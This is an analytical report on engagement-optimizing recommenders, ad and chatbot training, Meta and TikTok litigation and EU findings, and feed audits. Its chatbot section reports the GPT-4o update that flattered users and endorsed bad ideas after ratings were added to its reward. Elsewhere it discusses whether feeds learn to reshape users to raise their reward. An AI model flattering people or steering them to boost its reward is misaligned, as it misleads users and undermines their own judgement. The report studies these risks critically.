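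Kuaishou's system uses the same kind of weighted sum as X, but learns the weights. Each time the app requests six videos, the system picks eight numbers between 0 and 4 to weight that user's predicted viewing time, likes, comments and so on. Each later visit counts 5% less than the one before, so a visit about fourteen ahead still counts half as much as the next one. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's records, the average gap between visits was 2.00 days with a basic version that counted only the next visit, and 1.96 days when later visits counted too. The live test compared the system with a standard search for good weights, so its gains don't isolate the effect of counting later visits either.

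Facebook's notification system estimates the long-run value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by more than a set threshold. Engineers adjusted the threshold to keep the new system's behaviour similar to the old one's, so the extra activity probably came more from choosing notifications better than from sending more of them. A second version, for people who run Facebook pages, learned to predict from several weeks of data which of them would stay active if notified.

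### Recommenders that generate their choices

Since 2025 Kuaishou has been replacing the usual chain of filters and rankers with a single model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates words. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test in which time spent in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and by 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version. Without a final step in which a reward model selected among the generated recommendations, the gains were 0.01% and 0.06%.

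The system uses reinforcement learning, but its reward model scores each video separately, so the training doesn't account for later visits. The engineers did judge the finished system partly by how much people used the app over seven days.

For someone who spends an hour a day on the app, a 0.54% increase is about 19 seconds. The two apps together have 400 million daily users. If each spent an hour a day, the same increase would add more than two million hours a day.

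The next version improved engagement again, but it cut views of new videos with little viewing history by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on the lighter app, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). The design in *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) shows that a company can protect something other than engagement if it decides to measure it. The design reserves quotas for new videos and for videos likely to earn shares or long viewing. In a week-long test on Kwai, Kuaishou's Brazilian app, usage time rose by 0.37% over the original design, the number of users returning after seven days by 0.19%, and the measure for new videos by 2.09%.

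*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day test in the part of Kuaishou that promotes local services, and puts the gain at hundreds of millions of yuan in annual revenue.

### Learning to bid and to write advertisements

An advertiser that buys space by auction has to spread a budget over a great many bids, and money spent now is not available later. This is a natural problem for reinforcement learning. *Techniques Toward Optimizing Viewability in RTB Ad Campaigns Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a bidder to reach a target for viewability, the share of advertisements that people have a real chance of seeing:

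reward = (1 − |viewability − target|)²

If the target is 70%, the bidder gets a reward of 0.81 for reaching either 60% or 80%, because overshooting usually wastes money. The software was ReAgent, which Facebook earlier called Horizon. The bidder plans over a campaign, but its reward doesn't depend on what viewers come to believe or want, so long-term planning is much less concerning in bidding than in a feed.

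Choosing which advertisement to show is closer to the problem of choosing what to show in a feed. In *DEAR*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used records from TikTok to train a system that decides whether to insert an advertisement, which one, and where. Its reward combines advertising income with a bonus if the user keeps scrolling and a penalty if they leave. The researchers tested it on recorded sessions, so there is no live gain to compare with those of the other systems.

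*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write advertisements that get clicks. An advertiser types in some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best.

To build the reward, Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of past advertisements that had the same image, title and audience but different text. They trained a second model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate. They then trained AdLlama to write text that this second model scored highly, with penalties for long text and for moving too far from the original model. The objective has no separate term for accuracy or for buyers' satisfaction with their purchases. Jiang and colleagues would have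 preferred to use purchases, but these are so rare that the data were too noisy.

Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Advertisers who used it got a click rate 6.7% higher than those who used a model trained only to imitate good examples, so a rate of 2% would become about 2.13%. The estimate is imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.03 implies a plausible range from under 1% to about 13%. AdLlama's users also created 18.5% more ad variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that advertisers were satisfied. The researchers didn't ask viewers anything.

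AdLlama writes ad text without information about who will read it, and its reward doesn't measure anything after the click. It can learn phrases that get clicks from people in general, but it can't tailor its text to influence one person over time. Experiments on persuasion are needed to show whether such advertisements change what people buy or believe.

### What X's code reveals and omits

X's published ranking formula is myopic, but the code also contains other rules. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes several that were released in August. A complaint affects ranking only if the post reached the complainer in their home feed, which makes it harder for an organised group to bury a post. The code can boost recent, little-seen posts from authors with small followings. A final step separates similar posts, which somewhat reduces predicted engagement.

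X released the program that trains the ranking model but supplied synthetic data to run it on, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training and see what the model learned from real users. X also published the ranking weights without explaining how it chose them. Antipov notes that some settings differ between experimental groups, which suggests that X tests alternatives on its users. If staff keep whichever settings bring people back most often, the feed is being optimized for longer-term results than its formula takes into account.

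Less has been published about advertising than about feeds. In January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code that selects advertisements too, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's *x algorithm*, a description updated in May, lists advertisements as one of the feed's sources. In July Musk promised to publish the entire codebase, and Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers had fallen short. Antipov's list of the components in the August release doesn't include the advertising auction.

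### Chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

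This is the closest real case to the simulated experiments in which chatbots learned to please whoever rated them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The ratings rewarded immediate approval, and there is no sign that the model was planning for later conversations.

Advertising gives chatbot companies another reason to prolong conversations. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said that advertisements would not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check the second claim without knowing the rewards used in training. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements in most countries. Anthropic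 has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements.

### Do these systems meet the conditions?

In theory, a system can learn to increase its reward by changing its users if that reward depends on their later behaviour, its actions can change the users, and it has enough data to learn how its actions affect that reward.

SlateQ, Facebook's notifications and Kuaishou's retention system clearly meet the first condition. YouTube's other model meets it for a few hours at a time. OneRec, AdLlama and X's formula don't, at least in training. But if a company chooses between versions of these systems by retention, that could still introduce a long horizon, as selection did for the myopic learners Krueger and colleagues tested.

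Facebook's Horizon platform comes close to testing the second condition directly. Before training starts, it can check whether any recorded feature of a user's situation both responds to the system's actions and predicts the reward. If none does, planning ahead is pointless and a simpler method will do. Gauci and colleagues wanted to catch badly framed problems, but the same check would also reveal an incentive to influence users. However, a problem can pass because of a feature unrelated to the user's beliefs or tastes, such as the number of notifications they haven't opened yet.

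Kuaishou randomly assigned users in a live test, and one group began opening the app more often. This adds causal evidence that the system changed users' behavior, but it is unclear whether the system also changed what they wanted.

The third condition is the most doubtful. These companies have vast amounts of data, and Facebook retrained its notification model every day on batches of tens of millions of examples, but slow effects are hard to find in old records. The usual correction weights each recorded action by how much more likely the new system is to take it than the old one was, and these weights multiply over a series of actions. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one record that turned out well by chance can dominate the training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists these exploding weights among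 the field's open problems.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by correcting only for the current choice and capping the weight at about 20. When they tried a cap of about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. With this shortcut, the model values a video by the viewing that followed it under earlier recommenders, rather than by the viewing the model could itself obtain later from a viewer it had changed. This makes it harder for the model to learn to influence viewers over a long period.

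The obstacle may not last. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the off-policy correction to later choices in the same session. Companies can also get around the obstacle by retraining often, because a strategy can then develop in small steps that each appear in fresh data. Facebook's notification model at first performed as well as the old system, then did better as it learned from the results of its own decisions.

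### Better service or changed users

A randomised test can establish that a new system caused more engagement than the old one, but not why. In the SlateQ example, the system records the same 9 more minutes whether video B leads to them because it is the first lecture in a good course or because it leaves the viewer wanting more outrage.

Engineers tend to interpret favorable changes in use as signs that users are more satisfied. One of Chen and colleagues' refinements left viewing time unchanged but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which they took as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". The next refinement raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos, and they described that as a better experience too. Both interpretations may be right, but neither test measured enjoyment. Cai and colleagues similarly treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction,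 although someone who checks an app compulsively also comes back sooner. The assumption failed with the GPT-4o update, when users in the early trials liked a version that the company soon decided was bad for them.

Kuaishou's gain grew for about 100 days before it levelled off. The system was still learning then, and its users may have been changing as well. Researchers could separate the two effects by freezing the system to see whether the gain keeps growing, or by giving both groups the same feed afterwards. If the people who had used the new system still opened the app more often, the system had changed them, or at least their habits. Cai and colleagues report neither test. Even a lasting difference might be welcome, for example if people had discovered a hobby, so researchers would also have to ask users whether they were glad of the change.

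## Company documents, court cases and regulators' findings

The engineers who published these tests recorded what people did and seldom asked how they felt about it, but other staff at the same companies did ask. Much of what those staff found became public only because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, which began reporting on them in September 2021. Lawsuits have since revealed more. These documents are the best evidence available of what the companies knew and decided to do about it, but much weaker evidence of how many people the products harmed.

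### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The documents the Journal obtained show that Facebook was also worried, for commercial reasons, that people had been posting and commenting less.

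The new formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment or a reshare with text. It then multiplied these points according to how closely the two people were connected. It scored angry comments the same as friendly ones, so a few long, angry comments could outweigh many likes.

Facebook staff soon reported that the change was rewarding angry posts. Data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they also found that posts that drew many angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The data scientists'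 findings deserve more weight, because politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own conduct.

Facebook changed the formula in stages. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the value of an emoji reaction had fallen from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in April 2020. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. In 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting posts about politics and health for being predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other subjects if it materially reduced the interactions the formula was meant to increase.

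Facebook wanted to encourage conversation, chose a poor measure of it, learned that the measure favoured divisive posts, and kept much of it in place for two years or more. This is good evidence that the company knew about the problem, though none of it suggests that anyone there set out to make people angry. The tests also show that the weights affected what people saw, but they don't show whether users became angrier or more partisan as a result.

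### What Instagram users told Meta

The most famous claim in Haugen's documents, from a 2019 slide for staff, is that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, objected that the slide's headline didn't specify that the figure covered only girls who had body image issues. Researchers asked users about twelve problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and then asked those who had a given problem whether Instagram made it better, worse or neither. Among teenage girls who had body image issues, 32% said worse, 22% said better and about 46% said it made no difference.

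So the figure is a third of the girls who were already struggling, not a third of all girls. Meta added that for each of the other eleven problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both corrections are fair. But they also rely on girls' own judgement of how Instagram affects them, and those judgements are as good evidence that it worsens body image as that it eases loneliness. I would doubt both answers equally, since nobody can observe how the girls would have felt without the app.

 

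A later survey asked 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries about comparing their appearance with other people's on the app. If the sample were random, percentages from it would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. But even a sample this large can't show whether Instagram causes these comparisons, because people who worry about their looks may compare themselves more both on and off the app.

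Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021, surveyed more than 200,000 users in 2021 about what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. Among those under 16, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances, more than a quarter reported witnessing hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. People can remember events like the first two fairly well over a week, but to give the third answer they also had to judge what caused a feeling.

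Béjar's figures look far worse than the ones Meta publishes, partly because Meta's public reports estimate how common rule-breaking content is, not how many users see it. If one post in 2,000 contained bullying, the published rate would be 0.05%, but a teenager who saw 2,000 posts a week would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such post that week. Meta's estimates also exclude the many distressing posts that it doesn't class as violations.

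### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey company Nielsen, in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. They then reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The study became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta called off further work and told staff that the existing "media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher replied that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to what the tobacco industry had done.

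Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, which is little evidence of what Facebook itself does. The objection is serious because participants know they have quit, so there is no placebo, and someone who expects a week off to help may report that it did. Independent deactivation trials have the same problem.

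But the objection is a reason to run a better study, such as one that records people's expectations beforehand or follows them for longer. The school districts say Meta chose to stop investigating. If they are right, Mercury is better evidence of the company's attitude to the question than of the answer. Like any trial of quitting, even a flawless version could not have isolated the effect of the ranking algorithm.

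### Two verdicts in two days

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, long kept such questions away from American juries. The recent cases avoid it by targeting the companies' own conduct, such as their design choices and public statements. As PBS reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, New Mexico's lawyers argued that Meta was responsible for algorithms that spread harmful material to children, whoever had posted it.

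On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In June the judge refused a new trial, and an appeal followed in July.

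The sums differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Decision in 2026 | Sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, 24 March | $375 million | 75,000 violations at $5,000 each |
| Los Angeles jury, 25 March | $6 million | One woman's damages, plus punishment |
| New Mexico judge, 6 August | $567 million | Treatment, prevention and other services over five years |
| Settlement with 47 states, 26 August | Up to $17.1 billion | Negotiation |

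New Mexico's First Judicial District Court explains in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that the jury reached the figure of 75,000 violations by estimating how many people under 18 used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The figure is therefore not a count of injured children. It includes teenagers who used Instagram happily but would have avoided it after an honest warning, and excludes any who knew the risks, used it anyway and became ill.

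The Los Angeles jury ruled on causation for only one person. Under California law, it had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the main cause. The average effect across all users could still be very small if a few people are badly affected and most are not.

### What the New Mexico judge relied on

The second phase of the New Mexico case took place in May without a jury. Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category for harms to a whole community. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

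His judgment quotes several internal presentations. One from May 2020, "Teen Fundamentals", called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens" and said that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight is the last to mature. A diagram in it showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and less time spent. Another presentation, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were on it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like".

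According to a June 2023 presentation to Meta staff, the ranking of teenagers' feeds was "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan testified as an expert witness that Meta could train the same systems towards other goals, such as education or what users say they value. He also found that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. This makes it less likely that the company was trying to reshape its users over months, although it sometimes looked further ahead. Facebook's notification system, for example, learned from several weeks of data.

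A recommender can do grave harm without manipulating the person who receives its recommendations. Meta's internal tests in June 2019 found that people who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts. An accompanying document stated that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The system was serving an interest that these users already had.

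Lawyers select the company documents that help their case. "Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of Meta's product studies, and the judgment quotes only a few lines of it. The opposing side can add context, and the figures on late-night use came from one of Meta's exhibits. But neither side has any reason to produce a representative sample of what the company's researchers found. A striking phrase in a slide may also be one employee's opinion, so the documents are most convincing where they record a measurement or a decision.

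Biedscheid relied on outside experts for evidence of cause and effect. Zachary Ward, a specialist in health modelling, combined the state's 2023 survey of young people with published research. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He also estimated that 21% of the children with mental health concerns had them because of social media. Together, the figures imply that nearly half of that age group had at least one concern, since 10 is 21% of about 48.

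This is a large effect, and the estimate depends on how well Ward separated the influence of social media on mood from that of mood on social media use. He adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, but adjustment can't show whether the low mood or the social media use came first. If half the difference arose because unhappy teenagers go online more, both of his figures would halve. The same doubt applies to a simpler comparison in the judgment, in which high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less.

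Ward's estimates also cover all social media. Biedscheid accepted that Meta shares responsibility with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, and he cited a 2024 survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. He acknowledged that poverty, abuse and violence affect young people's mental health, and that social media is valuable to isolated teenagers. He concluded that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of the state's youth mental health crisis. The law didn't require him to say how much of the crisis the platforms caused, and no expert had isolated the part due to ranking.

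The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, as Education Week (2026) reported, and ordered warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. The limit, equal to three hours a day, would not affect most light users. It would affect the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users, who spend at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month. The order covers only New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline. Meta promised to appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

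In late October, Francis Mathew, a different judge in the same district, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for unfair and deceptive trade practices. Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026) also reports that he thought the state was entitled to something closer to $220 billion. Such penalties punish deception, so the sum does not show how much psychological harm occurred, even though it is larger than the 47-state settlement.

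### The case against the verdicts

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the distinction between design and content is false. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram that has the same endless scroll and algorithm but shows only videos of paint drying. Nobody, he argues, would become addicted to it or sue over it. If the harm comes from what people watch, he reasons, holding a platform liable for its "design" means holding it liable for users' speech, which Section 230 forbids. Masnick expects companies to respond by removing lawful posts that might upset someone, and small platforms to suffer most because they can't afford the trials.

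The example shows that content matters, but design matters too, because an algorithm that selects the most gripping posts from millions has an effect that none of those posts would have alone. Whether the First Amendment protects such algorithms is a harder question. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that it protects a platform's editorial choices about its feed, but the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. A ranking formula based on predicted clicks may be close to that kind of feed.

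Critics also dispute the science. In Los Angeles, Meta argued that the plaintiff's troubles came from a difficult home life. A 2023 report from the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that existing research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Biedscheid cites the same report for other points, including its list of rival explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, such as gun violence and isolation. Jurors hear one life story in detail and must choose between two sets of paid experts. They have no control group and can't see how the same girl would have fared without Instagram.

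That is a strong reason not to treat a verdict as a scientific result, but a weaker reason to reject the verdicts as legal decisions. Courts have to decide such cases on the evidence available, and the New Mexico jury mainly had to decide whether Meta had misled people.

### The settlement with the states

A larger trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026, in which four states claimed that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children and hidden the dangers. It ended about a week later. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That figure is a maximum, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026).

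Under the proposed deal, Meta would set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook and build in pauses. It would also stop push notifications during weekday school hours, check ages more reliably, limit the display of "like" counts, strengthen parental controls, and filter material about eating disorders and self-harm. Some of these changes depend on similar action by TikTok and YouTube, according to the Associated Press article *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). The article lists no change to what the ranking system optimizes for.

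The $17 billion settlement equals about a month of Meta's revenue. It is not necessarily an admission, because Meta could have had reason to settle whatever it believed about its products. The company had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible, but if Meta saw even a little over a 1% chance of losing that much, it would have had reason to pay $17 billion to avoid it. The settlement also ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify, which reduced the public evidence.

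### Europe's case against the design

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A company can break the law just by failing to assess those risks, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone became ill. The European Commission, which enforces the act, has issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. The companies can reply before any final decision. A fine can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta.

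The first of these findings on addictive design came in February 2026, when the Commission objected to TikTok's endless supply of new videos. TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July the Commission made a similar finding against Meta, accusing it of disregarding information about how long minors use Instagram and Facebook at night, and of offering time limits that users can easily dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a recommender less oriented to engagement. These demands would change the algorithm more than the American settlement does, but they are less restrictive than Australia's ban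 on accounts for under-16s.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and the finding's importance mainly strategic and symbolic. The Commission's statement that scrolling puts the brain into "autopilot mode" is a loose summary of research and gives no estimate of how many people are affected or how badly.

In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole" effect in the recommender, in which watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of the same. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules,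 such as diaries of what someone eats in a day. Officials argued that these videos do harm through repetition, so the problem is how they are selected. This answers part of Masnick's objection.

The investigators concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. They want TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". In September the Commission had proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see.

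Even a myopic system will show more sad videos to someone who lingers on them, whether it is deepening the person's mood or only following it. An analysis of the videos can establish the repetition but not which of the two is happening. TikTok may have been better able to find out. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report that the company withheld safeguards against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users, including a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. His death can't show what the safeguards would have done for him, but comparing the two groups' well-being might have shown how they affected other users.

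The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests.

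## Audits of what recommender systems show people

Universities, newspapers and campaign groups have run tests similar to the Commission's and published their methods. These audits measure what a deployed system shows people. Counting posts is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell how much the system is responsible for them, because users also shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow and what to watch. Someone who sees many angry political posts may have sought them out.

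### Test accounts, donated data and platform records

One method uses automated test accounts, called sock puppets. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes bots with an assigned interest in gaming, food or both. The bots connected through American servers and watched about 500 videos a day, in sessions of varying length so that TikTok wouldn't detect them. Because researchers control everything an account does, they can run two accounts that differ in one respect and attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to the system's response to it. They need several copies of each account because even identical accounts get different feeds.

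Auditing a feed can also change it. TikTok plays each video as it loads, and its system may count this as interest. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a way to collect about 60 recommendations per test account without triggering a "watch", which let the researchers check that TikTok had learned each account's intended politics. The bigger weakness of test accounts is that they don't behave quite like real users.

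Volunteers donate data by installing a browser extension or handing over their viewing history. These data record real behaviour, but volunteers may not be typical users, and their histories mix the algorithm's choices with their own. Researchers can partly separate the two by comparing each video with what the person had previously liked or watched. *AutoLike* (2025) reports that one such study found that TikTok personalised its recommendations 30–50% of the time, and that likes and follows had the most influence. A cleaner approach is to compare the person's feed with the chronological feed they would have seen at the same moment.

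Platform records cover every user, and a company can randomly assign some users to a feed without the algorithm. Such an experiment gives the best comparison, but outsiders depend on the company to run one and release the results. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data, though *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) questioned whether platforms would fully comply.

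### Twitter's study of its own politics

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group, which included nearly two million daily users, to study posts by politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. Most of the team worked at Twitter. They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second, and measured amplification like this:

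amplification = (chance of seeing the group's posts in a ranked feed ÷ chance in a chronological feed) − 1

In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%; in Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Germany showed no significant difference. Parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to what many people expected.

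Yet individual politicians on the right had no significant advantage over those on the left. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In chronological feeds, each politician reaches a different 100 people, so each party reaches 200. Ranked feeds double each politician's reach to 200. If the first party's politicians reach the same 200 people, the party's total reach is unchanged and its amplification is zero. If the second party's politicians have no audience in common, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 100%.

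Huszár and colleagues couldn't determine why Twitter's algorithm amplified the right more. Parties use Twitter in different ways, and an algorithm that predicts engagement could favour one side's style without anyone at the company intending it. The comparison probably understates the algorithm's influence, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had found through ranked feeds and shared.

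### What engagement ranking selected, and what users wanted

Huszár and colleagues measured whose posts people saw, but not what the posts were like or whether people wanted them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied both without Twitter's help in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who completed the survey 1,730 times in total. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. On average, the two sets shared only 2.35 posts. The extension skipped advertisements, whose delivery other researchers audit separately.

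Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They judged what the writer felt, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the writer was attacking the other side and whether the post changed how they felt about people on the left and right.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* gives some of the results as percentages.

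| Share of political posts that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the writer's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The algorithm added about one angry post for every ten political posts, in a feed where many political posts were already angry. Across all posts, the anger that writers expressed rose by 0.47 SD and the anger that readers felt rose by 0.27 SD, where the SD measures how much the average rating of a chronological feed varies between users. Reading the ranked posts also made users feel 0.17 SD worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own. But it made them a little happier too, by 0.12 SD, so the algorithm was selecting for emotion in general and for anger most of all.

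The last two rows are evidence against a filter bubble. The ranked feed contained more posts from the other side than the chronological one, and these replaced moderate posts, whose share fell from 41% to 34%. People can see more posts from their opponents this way and like them less, and adding opposing views to a feed wouldn't solve that problem.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts to the chronological feed's overall (by 0.06 SD), but they preferred the chronological feed's political posts (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for politics, the more engaging feed showed people posts they said they wanted less.

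This is some of the best evidence that a deployed feed bypasses its users' considered judgement, but what people say they want is an imperfect guide to that judgement. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants describing an ideal feed thought partly about what other people ought to see. Someone who enjoys political fights may also be reluctant to admit it to a researcher.

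Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly twenty posts by how much the user wanted to see posts like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of those without such attacks, the attacks became much less common and the feed still matched users' stated preferences just as well. They didn't test how this would affect engagement.

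The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left, although most of the political results held for participants on both the left and the right. A bigger limitation is that they had to read and rate every post, including those they might normally have scrolled past. The audit also captured each feed at a single moment, so it couldn't measure long-term effects. Over the years, an algorithm can change the chronological feed too, by influencing whom people follow and what they post.

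In a later study, researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their "For You" and "Following" feeds against the answers (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers think this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). The mismatch was greater for left-leaning users, but the reason is unclear (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

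X's published weights are 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a 2% chance of an angry reply adds 0.10 to a post's score, while a 15% chance of a like adds 0.075. X's former head of product responded that the algorithm had changed since the study (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). That may be true, but outsiders would need to repeat the audit to find out whether the mismatch has gone.

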